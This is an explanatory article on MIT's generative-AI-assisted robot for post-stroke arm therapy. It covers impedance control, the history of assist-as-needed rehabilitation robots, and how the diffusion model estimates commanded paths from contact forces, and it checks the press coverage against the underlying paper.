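# The MIT generative AI system for stroke rehabilitation

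## What did MIT announce in August 2026?

On 5 August 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a robotic system for physical therapy after a stroke. A robot moves the patient's weakened arm through an exercise. A generative AI model, related to those that produce images, helps set how firmly the robot moves the arm. The robot is meant to ease off when the patient does more of the work and give more support when the patient does less. Johannes Lachner and Noah Geiger developed the system at MIT. They hope physical therapists will eventually train such robots themselves, by example.

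The announcement was based on two separate pieces of work, a journal paper and a therapy project. In the paper, *Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, Geiger, Asfour and colleagues (2025) describe the AI model and the controller that runs the robot. They trained the model partly on arm movements with eight healthy adults. In the tests they report, a robot slid over obstacles and pushed pegs into holes, and no patient took part. They leave the robot's use in therapy to the other project, which was still collecting data in Munich at the time of the announcement.

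In MIT News' *Personalized physical therapy*, Lachner gives the goal as "not to replace therapists, but to extend their reach", and considers therapists' ability to train their own robot a core innovation. The first prototype was based on more modest sessions, in which healthy volunteers lifted an arm or reached outwards with the robot while deliberately varying their effort. An operator steered the robot by teleoperation, in which a headset tracked the operator's hand and the robot copied its movements. Operators also steered the robot across an obstacle course, which Lachner calls a "physical parkour of motion". The Munich team is recording working therapists, who wear force-sensing gloves in front of cameras, and the recordings will be used to train a new model.

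Geiger says that most generative models in robotics deal with motion, while the team's model is "among the first" to learn how to respond to touch, force and resistance. The qualifier "among" is accurate, because Geiger and colleagues discuss an earlier system, the Adaptive Compliance Policy, which uses camera images and force readings to predict how yielding a robot should be. Their model uses no cameras, only the robot's motion and the measured contact forces.

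A smaller mismatch is that MIT News describes a dual-arm robot, while Geiger and colleagues ran their published experiments with a single robotic arm and list a two-armed version as a future goal.

### People, institutions and funding

Lachner did the work as a postdoctoral fellow in MIT's departments of Mechanical Engineering and of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, and is now an assistant professor at Purdue University. His fellowship came from a programme MIT runs with the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. According to *Johannes Lachner*, an MIT School of Engineering profile from his time as a fellow, he planned to build the actions of human therapists into robot-aided treatment. He also wanted to compare the geometry of movements in stroke survivors and unimpaired people, as a possible way to measure impairment.

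Geiger, the paper's first author, came to MIT as a visiting student from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, where he earned his master's degree in 2025. He has since joined a management trainee programme at the engineering company Bosch. Tamim Asfour, his co-author at Karlsruhe, is a professor of humanoid robotics.

The third author, Neville Hogan, is a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT and directs its Newman Laboratory for Biomechanics and Human Rehabilitation. The new project builds on that laboratory's earlier therapy robots, which Hogan describes as limited to reaching movements in a plane. The therapy project's partners are Cristina Piazza, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, and Pfennigparade, an outpatient rehabilitation centre in Munich. Piazza is not an author of the paper, and the announcement does not mention Asfour, who is.

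MIT News lists the Novo Nordisk fellowship programme and the Technical University of Munich's Global Program as funders, along with support from KUKA Robotics, a German robot manufacturer. KUKA also makes the robot used in all the published experiments, a seven-jointed arm called the LBR iiwa, and Lachner was a senior research engineer at the company before he came to MIT. Hogan co-founded Interactive Motion Technologies, a rehabilitation-robot company that later became part of Bionik Laboratories. Such ties are ordinary in robotics, and Geiger and colleagues have published their code and the designs of their test pieces so that other laboratories can check the work.

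The project became public in stages:

- **September 2025.** Geiger, Asfour, Hogan and Lachner post the paper as a preprint.
- **By August 2026.** The journal *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* makes the paper available.
- **5 August 2026.** MIT publishes the announcement. Anne Wilson of the mechanical engineering department wrote it, as a reprint, MIT's *Personalized Physical Therapy*, records.
- **2 September 2026.** *Newsweek* covers the system in an article by Claudia Tanner.
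- **20 October 2026.** *MIT Technology Review* publishes "Robotic therapy for stroke patients".

The press coverage reported no new results. In its note on the *Newsweek* article, MIT News describes a system that combines wearable force sensors with camera recordings of therapists. This describes the Munich recordings and does not fit the published model. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the October article repeats Lachner's August statements that early robot experiments had shown the approach to be feasible and that a long-term clinical study would follow.

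### Stroke, the arm and the therapist's hands

A stroke is sudden brain damage caused by a failure of the brain's blood supply. According to the medical review *Stroke*, most strokes happen when a blood vessel is blocked, and the rest happen when one bursts. Brain tissue that loses its blood supply dies. If that tissue helped control an arm, the arm becomes weak or clumsy even though its muscles are uninjured, because the signals to them arrive too weakly, at the wrong time, or in the wrong combination.

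This is a common outcome. HealthDay's *Wearable Wrist Device Could Boost Stroke Rehab* (2026) cites figures from the University of Massachusetts Amherst that nearly 800,000 people in the United States have a stroke each year, more than three-quarters of them have some arm disability, and the disability continues for about 40% of those. That is roughly 600,000 people a year with an affected arm, including 240,000 with a lasting problem.

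Treatment consists largely of repeating movements so that the nervous system can adapt and regain some control. A therapist guides much of this practice by hand, and may carry the weight of the forearm while the patient tries to raise it, steady the elbow, or hold back a little so that the patient has to finish the movement alone. Spider's Web's *Robot zapamięta dotyk fizjoterapeuty. Potem zastąpi jego ręce* (2026), a Polish article on the MIT system, describes how a therapist notices muscles tensing, an arm beginning to tremble, or a patient swinging the whole trunk to spare a weak joint. The therapist responds at once, without choosing from preset levels of force. A patient may also need much more help one day than the day before, and a robot that repeats a fixed path cannot allow for that.

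Hands-on work of this kind takes a lot of staff time. Cuffari (2026), in *AI-Powered Robotics Are Personalizing Rehabilitation*, reports that patients routinely get less therapy, and less often, than clinical guidelines recommend. She compares the 1,075 to 1,090 movement attempts per robot session in RATULS, a trial of robot-assisted arm training, with the tens of functional movements that observers have counted in ordinary arm sessions. The comparison is loose because robot-assisted attempts and functional movements are different units, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The comparison also doesn't show whether the extra repetitions lead to better recovery, which trials have to determine.

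MIT News also cites a growing shortage of physical therapists but gives no figure. *Recommendations for Upper Limb Motor Recovery*, an overview of British and European guidelines, reports a predicted 27% increase in Europe's need for rehabilitation and long-term care over three decades. Cuffari also points to money and logistics as obstacles, and notes that cost, training and infrastructure limit access to existing rehabilitation robots. A new robot would have to be cheap and easy to run to widen access much.

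The announcement's stroke figures are old. MIT News says stroke affects 15 million people each year and leaves 5 million with long-term impairments. Both numbers already appear in the European Brain Council's *Stroke fact sheet August 2011* (2011), which also lists 5 million deaths. *Global, regional, and national burden of stroke and its risk factors, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Stroke Risk Factor Collaborators, 2024) estimates 11.9 million new strokes in 2021, with a range of 10.7 to 13.2 million, and the World Stroke Organization's *Vision and strategy* uses a rounded 12 million. The same Global Burden of Disease project has newer estimates for 2023, of 13.2 million new strokes and 6.8 million deaths. MIT's 15 million is about 14% higher than even the newest estimate.

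The 5 million figure is harder to check because these estimates count new strokes, deaths, survivors and years of healthy life lost, but not people newly disabled each year. It is probably the right order of magnitude. The number of survivors, 104.8 million in 2023, matters more for rehabilitation.

### Stiffness, damping and impedance control

To copy even part of what a therapist's hands do, engineers need to specify how a robot should feel to the person it touches. The two main quantities are *stiffness* and *damping*, and a door with a hydraulic closer has both. When you push the door open, a spring pushes back, harder the further the door goes. Stiffness is the spring's force per unit of displacement. The closer also contains oil, which resists more the faster the door moves and not at all when it stands still. This resistance is damping, and it takes energy out of the movement so that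 the door settles instead of swinging back and forth.

A robot can imitate both with its motors. Engineers measure stiffness in newtons per metre (N/m), and Geiger and colleagues started their robot at 800 N/m. At that setting, the robot resists a displacement of 1 cm with a force of 800 × 0.01 = 8 newtons, about the weight of an 800-gram bag of flour. At 200 N/m, it resists the same displacement with only 2 newtons. Engineers measure rotational stiffness in newton-metres per radian. The team started at 150, at which the robot resists a one-degree twist of its hand with a torque of about 2.6 newton-metres.

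A patient's arm usually pushes and twists at the same time. Engineers call the combined force and turning moment a *wrench*. A sensor at the end of the KUKA arm measures the wrench's six components, which are the force along each of three axes and the moment about each.

*Impedance control*, which Hogan set out in 1985, puts these pieces together. The controller does not force the robot's hand to an exact position. It makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper joined it to a moving target. Along one direction the rule is

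force = stiffness × (target position − actual position) − damping × velocity.

If the target rises during an arm-lifting exercise and the patient's arm lags behind, the virtual spring stretches and the robot pulls the arm upwards. When the arm keeps up, the spring stays slack and the robot adds almost no force. Northwestern University's *Robotic exoskeleton could redefine how stroke survivors relearn to walk* (2026) also uses the comparison with a spring. It describes a therapist and a patient who each wear a leg exoskeleton, joined by a virtual link that acts like springs and shock absorbers.

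Geiger and colleagues note that a robot that is too stiff can jam against an obstacle, that one that is not stiff enough may fail to do the task, and that finding good stiffness values by hand is slow. Their system starts stiff and uses the AI model's output to soften the robot during contact, by different amounts in different directions. For arm therapy, they suggest a variant in which the robot would stay stiff against sideways drift, while its stiffness along the intended movement would depend on whether the patient can make that movement alone.

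## How much should a robot help a patient move?

A robot that lifts a weak arm can complete the exercise while the patient does nothing, so the patient gets no practice. If the robot helps too little, a badly affected patient never reaches the target and may give up. Designers of therapy robots have spent about four decades looking for a rule that sets the help between these extremes.

*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) lists the usual reasons for a robot to help. The patient can fit more movements into a session, the movement stretches stiff muscles, and the brain receives sensations that the patient could not produce unaided. Help also motivates patients to continue. One stroke survivor in studies by the reviewers' group asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" The review adds that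 nobody had verified these reasons extensively.

There are also reasons to limit a robot's help. According to the *guidance hypothesis*, from research on motor learning, physical guidance can reduce learning because a guided movement is a different task from an unguided one, and the learner no longer has to work out how to make the movement. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer add a "slacking hypothesis", that a robot could reduce recovery if its help leads patients to put in less effort or attention.

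### Impedance control and MIT-MANUS

Industrial robots mostly control position, and some control force. Hogan, in *Impedance Control* (1985), argued that neither is enough when a robot handles an object, because the robot and the object are then mechanically coupled. Buerger, Palazzolo and colleagues, in *Adapting Robot Behavior to Suit Patient Needs and Abilities* (2004), explain why this matters in therapy. Position control works well when the robot is much stiffer than whatever it touches, and force control works well when the robot is much softer. A therapy robot and a human arm are roughly matched in stiffness, so each changes how the other moves.

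Suppose a patient's arm tenses halfway through a reach. A position-controlled robot would push as hard as it could to stay on its path. A force-controlled robot would keep applying its set force even if the arm went the wrong way. With impedance control, a soft virtual spring would pull the arm back gently.

Hogan's laboratory at MIT built its first therapy robot, MIT-MANUS, on this principle. The project began in 1989, and Burke Rehabilitation Hospital used the robot daily from 1994, according to *Rehabilitation robotics*, a report on a later extension of the machine. The patient sits at a table with the forearm strapped to the end of a jointed linkage. The linkage carries the arm's weight, and two motors push the hand with up to 45 newtons within a 38 by 46 cm area. The motors drive the linkage without gears, which keeps friction below 2 newtons and the inertia at the hand below 1.7 kg.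 A patient can therefore push the robot easily, a property engineers call *backdrivability*.

A simple video game showed the patient a target and the current position of the hand. In the version that Buerger and colleagues describe, the patient reached from the centre to one of eight targets arranged in a circle, and then back. The robot timed its help by a *minimum-jerk* path, a smooth curve that resembles a healthy reach:

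distance covered = L × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

Here L is the length of the reach and s is the fraction of the allotted time that has passed. On a 10 cm reach, the reference point moves only about 1 cm in the first quarter of the time, reaches 5 cm halfway through, and slows again near the target. The closer the patient kept to the desired movement, the less the robot pushed.

By 2004 the laboratory had treated more than 250 patients with MIT-MANUS, and its early trials reported modest reductions in impairment. Hogan published results on the robot and also had a commercial interest in it. He shares a 1995 patent for an "Interactive Robotic Therapist" with Hermano Igo Krebs and two others. His company, Interactive Motion Technologies, sold MIT-MANUS as the InMotion2, according to *Effects of upper limb robot-assisted therapy on motor recovery*. Bionik's InMotion ARM is a later commercial version.

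By 2004, Hogan's laboratory had built robots for vertical arm movement, the wrist and the hand, because patients who trained the shoulder and elbow improved there but not in the wrist or hand. His remark to MIT News that the earlier work "was confined to reaching on a plane" is true of MIT-MANUS but leaves out these other robots.

Extending the robot's movement beyond a flat plane was difficult because the vertical attachment had about 10 newtons of friction and 5.5 kg of inertia, too much for a weak patient to move comfortably. Engineers used force feedback to make both feel about six times smaller. At that setting the controller lost *passivity*, meaning it could put more energy into a contact than was stored or supplied. Buerger and colleagues report that the attachment remained stable anyway, because a human arm is not stiff enough to make it unstable.

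### Adjusting the help to performance

A fixed spring suits some patients better than others, and a patient who improves outgrows it. In 2003 Krebs, Hogan and their colleagues published a controller for MIT-MANUS that adjusted its settings as the patient's performance changed. They called the approach performance-based progressive therapy.

The controller treats aiming and progress separately. If the hand drifts sideways off the line to the target, a virtual spring pulls it back. Along the line, a virtual wall follows the minimum-jerk path and pushes the hand only if the hand falls behind. Between the wall and the target the robot applies no force, so a capable patient can finish the reach unaided and as fast as they like. The variant Geiger and colleagues suggest for arm therapy divides the task similarly.

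During therapy, the controller adjusts two settings, the time allowed for movements and the sideways stiffness. It allows less time for the next movements if the patient reaches the target before the wall does, and more if the patient can't keep up. It lowers the sideways stiffness when the patient aims well and raises it when they aim poorly. The wall's stiffness stays fixed. After every fifth game, the patient sees a bar graph with scores for starting the movement, moving to the target, aiming and reaching the target.

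Buerger and colleagues show the settings for one patient with a long-standing stroke. Over six weeks, the time allowed at the end of a session fell from about 3.75 to 2.25 seconds, and the stiffness from about 215 to 155 N/m. The force opposing a 2 cm sideways drift would thus have fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 newtons. During the first session, the patient slowed down for a few games but aimed much better, and the controller responded by allowing slightly more time and greatly reducing the stiffness. These results show that the adjustment worked as intended in one person, but not that it caused the improvement.

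Hogan and his colleagues also reported larger gains with this method than with the earlier fixed programme. But they compared new patients with records of earlier patients, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the gain.

The controller also waited for the patient to start moving before it helped. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation (tAVNS)* describes a more recent version on the InMotion ARM, in which the patient tries alone for two seconds before the robot helps. A weakness of such triggers, according to Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, is that a patient can do just enough to set off the help and then "ride" the robot for the rest of the movement.

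### The forgetting rule

The problem gets worse when the robot has to lift the arm. In *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008) used Pneu-WREX, an air-powered exoskeleton that moves the arm in three dimensions. They kept its virtual spring soft, at about 109 N/m, so that patients could stray from the path and feel the result. But a relaxed arm needed about 40 newtons of lift, and to supply that, the spring would have to stretch by 40 ÷ 109 = 0.37 metres, leaving the hand 37 cm below its target. Reducing the sag to 2 cm would require a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, and the robot would then drag the arm along.

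They solved this by adding a separate lifting force, which the controller learned as the patient moved. The controller covered the space in front of the patient with a grid of 120 points and stored a force in three directions for each. When the hand sagged, it raised the stored force nearby. This gave accurate movements with a soft spring. However, once the hand was on the path, the controller lowered the force only if the hand rose above the path. A patient could gradually stop lifting and the exercise would continue as before.

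*Assist-as-needed* control tries to prevent this by giving patients only the help they need to complete the movement. The usual method is to make the robot's help decay unless errors renew it. In its simplest form the rule is

next help = f × current help + g × error.

The *gain* g sets how much help an error adds. The *forgetting factor* f is the share of the current help that carries over to the next repetition. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer classify the MIT-MANUS progression as a rule of this type with f = 1, so help stays the same when the error is zero. If f is below 1, help shrinks whenever the patient is doing well.

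Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived values for f and g from a model of how people learn. They asked which robot would minimise a weighted sum of squared error and squared help, with a weight λ on the help. People also ease off when a movement goes well, and in earlier tests with ten healthy walkers the average person kept a share f_H = 0.76 of their muscle force from one step to the next. If K is the stiffness of the leg, the best forgetting factor for the robot is

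f = f_H ÷ (1 + λK²).

With K = 3.0 newtons per centimetre and λ = 0.1, this gives 0.76 ÷ 1.9 = 0.40. The same model gives a gain of about 0.78 newtons per centimetre. The table starts with an arbitrary 20 newtons of help and shows what happens if the patient makes no errors.

| Repetition | Help with f = 0.40 | Help with f = 0.90 | Help with f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 N | 20.0 N | 20 N |
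| 2 | 8.0 N | 18.0 N | 20 N |
| 3 | 3.2 N | 16.2 N | 20 N |
| 4 | 1.3 N | 14.6 N | 20 N |
| 5 | 0.5 N | 13.1 N | 20 N |

If the fifth movement then misses by 5 cm, the help for the sixth is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.78 × 5 = 4.1 newtons. It fades again if the next movements go well. (The published rule has another term, which accounts for the artificial disturbance in the experiment.)

Because 1 + λK² is always greater than 1, the robot's forgetting factor is always lower than the person's, so the robot has to withdraw its help faster than the person withdraws effort. If the person eases off faster, the robot does the work.

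### Experiments on slacking

Emken and colleagues tested this prediction on ten healthy adults walking on a treadmill. To imitate an impairment, a robot pushed one leg upwards during each swing with a force of about 6% of body weight. It could also "help" by cancelling part of that push. To measure learning, the experimenters sometimes switched off both the push and the help without warning. People who had learned to press down against the push then stepped too low, an error called an *after-effect*.

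With help from the robot, the walkers made much smaller errors at the start. The help declined but never reached zero, because the controller treated ordinary variation between steps as error. The team then set the controller to ignore errors within three standard deviations of each walker's usual step, roughly 4 cm either way on average. The help then fell to zero for all ten walkers, and their after-effects did not differ significantly from those of unassisted learning.

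Four of the walkers repeated the test with f = 0.90, above the average human value of 0.76. The robot ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the after-effects largely disappeared, as predicted. But the test included only four people, all of them healthy, and they learned the task within tens of steps. Recovery from a stroke takes months and may follow different rules, as Emken and colleagues acknowledge.

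Wolbrecht and colleagues tested a continuous version of the forgetting rule on 11 people with long-standing arm impairment after a stroke. The participants followed a cursor back and forth between two targets 30 cm apart at chest height, 20 times with forgetting and 20 times without. The researchers told them to take an active part throughout.

Without forgetting, the robot's lifting force started at zero and gradually rose until the robot carried nearly 100% of the arm's weight. This happened at every level of impairment, even in participants who could do much of the lifting themselves. With forgetting, the robot gave more support to participants with worse scores on the Fugl-Meyer scale, which rates arm impairment from 0 to 66, with higher scores meaning less impairment. Tracking error was somewhat larger with forgetting but still averaged less than 2 cm.

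In another test, participants relaxed for the first five back-and-forth movements and then joined in. With forgetting, the robot reduced its force once they joined in, and reduced it most for mildly impaired participants. Without forgetting, the force stayed high. This sustained force is weaker evidence of slacking than the first test, because a controller without forgetting reduces its force only if the hand rises above the path. In the first test, the robot began with no lifting force and the participants let it take over.

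Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer cite a study in which people with incomplete spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when walking in a stiff robot than when therapists moved their legs by hand. The robot and the therapists differed in more than stiffness, so stiffness may not explain all of the reduction.

*Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, a review of computational models, describes adaptation as a trade-off between error and effort. On that account, anyone would let a reliable robot do more of the work, so slacking doesn't imply that patients are lazy. Engineers are still looking for ways to reduce it. *Evaluation of a novel real-time adaptive assist-as-needed controller* (Arantes, Bressan and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot study in which stroke patients used a controller that relies on muscle signals to prevent slacking. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for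 Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* (2026) proposes another method.

These experiments show that forgetting makes people work harder during a session. Wolbrecht and colleagues did not test whether forgetting improves recovery, but they proposed training two groups with different forgetting rates. Both groups would make nearly the same movements with different amounts of effort, so comparing their recovery would test whether effort matters.

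### Making the movement harder

If effort and error drive learning, a robot might do better to hinder the patient. It can resist the movement, as a weight or a thick liquid would. It can also exaggerate mistakes, a method called *error augmentation* or error amplification. For example, if the patient's hand curves to the left, the robot can push it further left. The patient then has to correct a larger error and may learn a stronger correction.

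Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer found reasonable evidence that resistance training without robots improves movement after stroke. They found less evidence for resistance training with robots. In the only randomised comparison they identified, by Stein and colleagues, one group of people with long-standing strokes trained against resistance from MIT-MANUS and another trained with its help. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them.

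The evidence cited for error augmentation includes work by Patton and colleagues with stroke survivors whose reaches curved away from a straight line. Once the robot stopped applying force, participants reached straighter after training that had exaggerated the curve than after training that had reduced it. In another experiment, stroke survivors with an uneven gait walked on a two-belt treadmill that made their gait more uneven, and some walked more evenly afterwards. Both effects were temporary, at least as far as the experiments followed them. The experiments show that the nervous system can still adapt after a stroke, but they leave open whether the improvement can last.

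Some evidence favors more robotic help. A study of a hand robot, HWARD, found greater gains in people who received a larger dose of robotic help than in those who received a smaller dose plus unassisted practice. Emken and colleagues also note that larger errors may speed up learning when mistakes are harmless, but that a large error can cause a fall in someone relearning to walk.

Resistance and help are arguably two ends of one scale. The best point on it may differ between patients, because resistance does little for someone who cannot reach the target at all and help does little for someone who reaches it easily. There were too few trials up to 2009 to establish when a robot should change from helping to resisting.

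### What hand-written rules leave out

Someone still has to choose the numbers in a rule with a forgetting factor. Wolbrecht and colleagues set the stiffness and damping of Pneu-WREX by trial and error until it felt soft and slightly springy. To choose the forgetting rate, they asked pilot participants to keep their arms limp and raised the rate until the robot could no longer bring the hand to a target 2.5 cm across. They used the highest rate that worked for all 11 patients. Emken and colleagues had a formula for f, but they used simulation to choose λ, which affects how much the robot helps. They picked a value that gave a reasonable balance between error and help.

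Most rules also need a desired path to measure error against. Engineers usually take it from healthy people's movements or from a formula such as minimum jerk. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer found no rigorous evidence that normal-looking paths are best for recovery. In *Upper-limb Robots after Stroke*, Kwakkel argues that healthy movement may be the wrong reference, because people adapt to a stroke by moving differently. On this view, a robot that corrects every departure from a healthy path may work against an adaptation that suits the patient.

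The harder limitation is that the rules use little information. In Pneu-WREX, the learned force depends on the hand's position and speed and on the targets for each. If a patient's arm sags, the robot adds the same extra lift whether the patient is tired or has lost interest, because the error is the same. A therapist might offer a tired patient a rest and encourage one who has lost interest. The experiment also needed this kind of judgement. Wolbrecht and colleagues did not strap the participants' trunks to the chair, because they had found that people lean into the straps for leverage and that spoken reminders to use only the arm were more effective.

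Adding sensors helps only up to a point. Electrodes on the skin can detect muscle effort directly, but sweat and small changes in placement alter the signal, so someone has to recalibrate them for every session. If a stroke has made the patient's muscle activity abnormal, a robot that follows those signals may move the arm the wrong way. Each new signal also requires another hand-written rule for how the robot should respond.

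*Learning Varying Physical Therapist-Patient Interactions for Robot-mediated Upper Limb Task-Specific Training* (Loh, Crocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with current robots, which offer ready-made modes such as support, resist, guide or assist-as-needed. A particular patient may need something that none of the available modes provides. The researchers want therapists to be able to create a new form of help on the spot by demonstrating it instead of programming it.

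## What does the generative model learn and compute?

Geiger and colleagues also replace hand-written rules with demonstrations, but their model learns a narrower task than helping a patient. It uses the motion of the robot's hand and the forces and torques on it to estimate the path an operator would have commanded to produce them. A conventional formula then uses that path to set the robot's stiffness.

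Suppose the robot's hand rests on a box and presses down with 16 newtons. The commanded position must be inside the box. If the robot's virtual spring has a stiffness of 800 N/m, that position is 16 ÷ 800 = 0.02 metres, or 2 cm, below the surface. This division works while the hand is still, but it is less accurate when the hand is sliding, turning or just touching down, because damping and inertia also affect the force. The model learns the relation from recorded examples that include such moments.

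### How diffusion models work

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. To train one, engineers first take clean examples, such as photographs, and add random noise in many small steps until almost nothing of the original is left. This forward process involves no learning. A formula gives the result at any step directly:

noisy value = √a × clean value + √(1 − a) × noise

Here the noise is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number a falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. For example, when a is 0.64, a pixel with a brightness of 1.0 and a random number of 0.5 has a noisy value of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

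A neural network then receives the noisy data and the step number, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = average of (true noise − predicted noise)²

over many examples, steps and random draws. If the network predicts 0.4 for the pixel above, the squared error is 0.01. A good prediction of the noise also gives the clean value, since (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 0.8 = 1.0. With the slightly wrong prediction of 0.4, the same calculation gives 1.075.

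This works because the values in real data depend on each other, and no network could do it for a single isolated pixel. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and a hand cannot move half a metre in a hundredth of a second.

To generate a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the computer removes part of it, and the two steps repeat until a plausible picture remains. A different random start gives a different picture. Engineers can also steer the process through *conditioning*, which means giving the network extra information, such as a written description of the picture.

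### Displacement in place of noise

In the robot's model, most of the "noise" is not random. It is the displacement between the place where the robot's hand is and the place where the operator commanded it to be. For each recorded moment, the training procedure computes

displacement = actual position − commanded position + a small random error

and then builds a training input from it:

input = commanded position + β × displacement

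The factor β depends on the diffusion step and acts as the noise level. In the box example, the commanded height is −2 cm and the actual height is 0, so the displacement is 2 cm upwards. Without the random error, β = 0.25 gives an input of −1.5 cm, and β = 1 gives the actual height. The random error is there to stop the network from memorising its training data.

The network also receives the measured wrench as its conditioning information. When the robot is running, the computer starts from the actual position and subtracts the predicted displacement over several steps:

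estimated command = actual position − predicted displacement

If the network predicts 1.9 cm for the hand on the box, the estimate is 1 mm too high.

These estimates trace out the *simulated zero-force trajectory* (sZFT). The name comes from Hogan's term *zero-force trajectory* (ZFT) for the commanded path, which the robot's hand would follow if nothing touched it. In a recording, the ZFT is known because the operator supplied it. The model reconstructs the same kind of path for contacts that nobody demonstrated.

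The robot therefore has two paths when it works alone. The first is the preprogrammed ZFT. For the published experiments, Geiger and colleagues set the robot to cancel its own weight, moved its arm by hand to a few key poses, and pressed a button to record each one. Software then joined the poses with minimum-jerk curves. On the obstacle course, this path deliberately ran through the obstacles. The second path is the sZFT, which the model keeps updating from the latest measurements. The robot keeps trying to follow the programmed path and uses the sZFT only to set its stiffness.

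Geiger and colleagues describe this as a division between an *information domain* and an *energy domain*. A computed path is information, so it can jump a metre sideways without breaking any physical law. Force and motion at the point of contact exchange energy and are constrained by physical laws. The learned model works only with information, and the impedance controller turns its output into force.

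This is an unusual use of diffusion. The standard theory explains why repeated denoising produces realistic samples when the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve). The displacement caused by pressing on a box does not follow that pattern, so the support for the method is mainly empirical. The word "generative" describes the model's family of techniques better than its task, which is to try to recover one particular path from a measurement. This gives it much less freedom than a picture generator has.

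### The comparison with ChatGPT

MIT News compares the system's technology with the one ChatGPT uses to generate images. The comparison fits DALL·E 3, the image model in ChatGPT until March 2025. VentureBeat (2025) describes DALL·E 3 as a diffusion transformer that learned to reconstruct images by removing noise from pixels. The robot's model also combines diffusion with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

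OpenAI then gave ChatGPT an image generator that is part of its GPT-4o model. An addendum to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts this generator with DALL·E and calls it autoregressive, which means that it produces its output piece by piece and predicts each piece from the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. MIT made its comparison 17 months later.

The GPT-4o generator may still use diffusion for part of the process. One of OpenAI's sample images shows a whiteboard diagram of a transformer passing its output to a diffusion stage. According to a guess in the newsletter Interconnects, an autoregressive pass makes a rough image and a diffusion model finishes it. If that is right, the GPT-4o generator, like the robot's model but unlike DALL·E 3, starts diffusion from something meaningful instead of random noise.

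The comparison is reasonable for a general reader if it refers to the family of methods, but it could mislead someone about what the model produces. Unlike a request for a picture of a cat, which has many good answers, each moment in the robot's recordings has one correct answer. The team can check that answer in millimetres, and it goes straight into another calculation instead of to a user who looks at it.

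### Recording the demonstrations

The training data must include both the commanded path and the actual one. Geiger and colleagues recorded both through teleoperation with an Apple Vision Pro headset, which needs no markers or gloves. The tracking software represents the hand as a skeleton of 27 joints, and the team used the middle finger's knuckle as the reference point for position and orientation. The robot's impedance controller used the tracked pose as its moving target.

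The obstacles blocked the robot but not the operator. When the operator's hand moved down through empty air, the robot's hand followed until it met a surface and stopped, while the operator's hand could keep going. The gap between the two stretched the virtual spring, so the robot pressed on the surface, and a sensor measured the wrench. The system recorded both paths and the wrench together. The operator's tracked path became the training target, and the robot's actual path and the wrench became the inputs.

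This arrangement labels the data automatically. Small errors in the hand tracking do little harm, because the target is the command the robot received, even if it didn't match the operator's hand. Guiding the robot's arm directly would not have worked as well, because the obstacle would have stopped the operator and the robot at the same point, leaving no gap between them to learn from.

However, the headset returns no force to the operator's hand, so an operator who moves a volunteer's arm through the robot can't feel the arm tense or tremble and has to judge by eye. The operator also doesn't directly choose how firm the robot is, because its force depends on the gap and on whatever stiffness the robot had during recording. The recordings therefore show where the operator aimed but much less about how firmly a therapist would have held the arm. The gloves in the Munich recordings measure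 force at the therapist's hands, which should capture some of this missing information.

The team made two sets of recordings. In the first, with 17,457 samples, the robot carried a light tool over an obstacle course, moving freely, touching down, sliding along surfaces and lifting off again. In the second, with 55,838 samples, the robot held a 600-gram prosthetic hand and moved the arms of eight healthy volunteers, who relaxed, cooperated or alternated between the two. The weight of a relaxed arm drags the robot's hand well below its target and produces a large force. Both the force and the gap between hand and target stay small when the volunteer cooperates.

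### How much training data?

Geiger and colleagues say that their 72,000 samples (an approximate total, since the two sets add up to 73,295), taken every 5 milliseconds, correspond to 1.6 hours of demonstration. But 72,000 samples at that rate cover only 6 minutes. The introduction to the journal version repeats both figures without explaining the discrepancy.

The two figures, 72,000 samples and 1.6 hours, agree exactly if each sample covers 80 milliseconds. The controller calculates stiffness over windows of 16 readings at 200 readings per second, so each window also lasts 80 milliseconds. A "sample" in the training data is therefore most likely also a window of 16 readings, with the windows laid end to end.

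The therapy recordings give an independent check. Eight volunteers made three kinds of movement under three sets of instructions, for 72 combinations. If each sample lasts 80 milliseconds, the 55,838 samples come to about 74 minutes, or 62 seconds per combination. If each lasts 5 milliseconds, they come to less than 5 minutes, or 3.9 seconds per combination, which is hardly enough time to raise and lower an arm once, and the volunteers did so repeatedly. So 1.6 hours is very probably the right duration. The samples could still be either windows of 16 readings or single readings taken 80 milliseconds apart, since both fit these figures.

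The distinction affects Geiger and colleagues' comparison of their 72,000 samples with the 100,000 that image-based diffusion models need to learn a single skill such as pushing a block. If each of their samples holds 16 readings, the data contain about 1.15 million readings, and the two counts are not directly comparable. The dataset is small in hours either way. It can be small partly because each reading has only 13 numbers, seven for the pose and six for the wrench, while a camera image has many thousands.

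### Inside the network

A Transformer processes a sequence of *tokens*, each a list of numbers. In the robot's model, each pose becomes one token. A pose starts as three numbers for position and four for orientation, and the network expands these seven numbers into 512. The network also adds codes for the pose's place in the sequence and for the diffusion step. The force and moment readings become a separate set of tokens.

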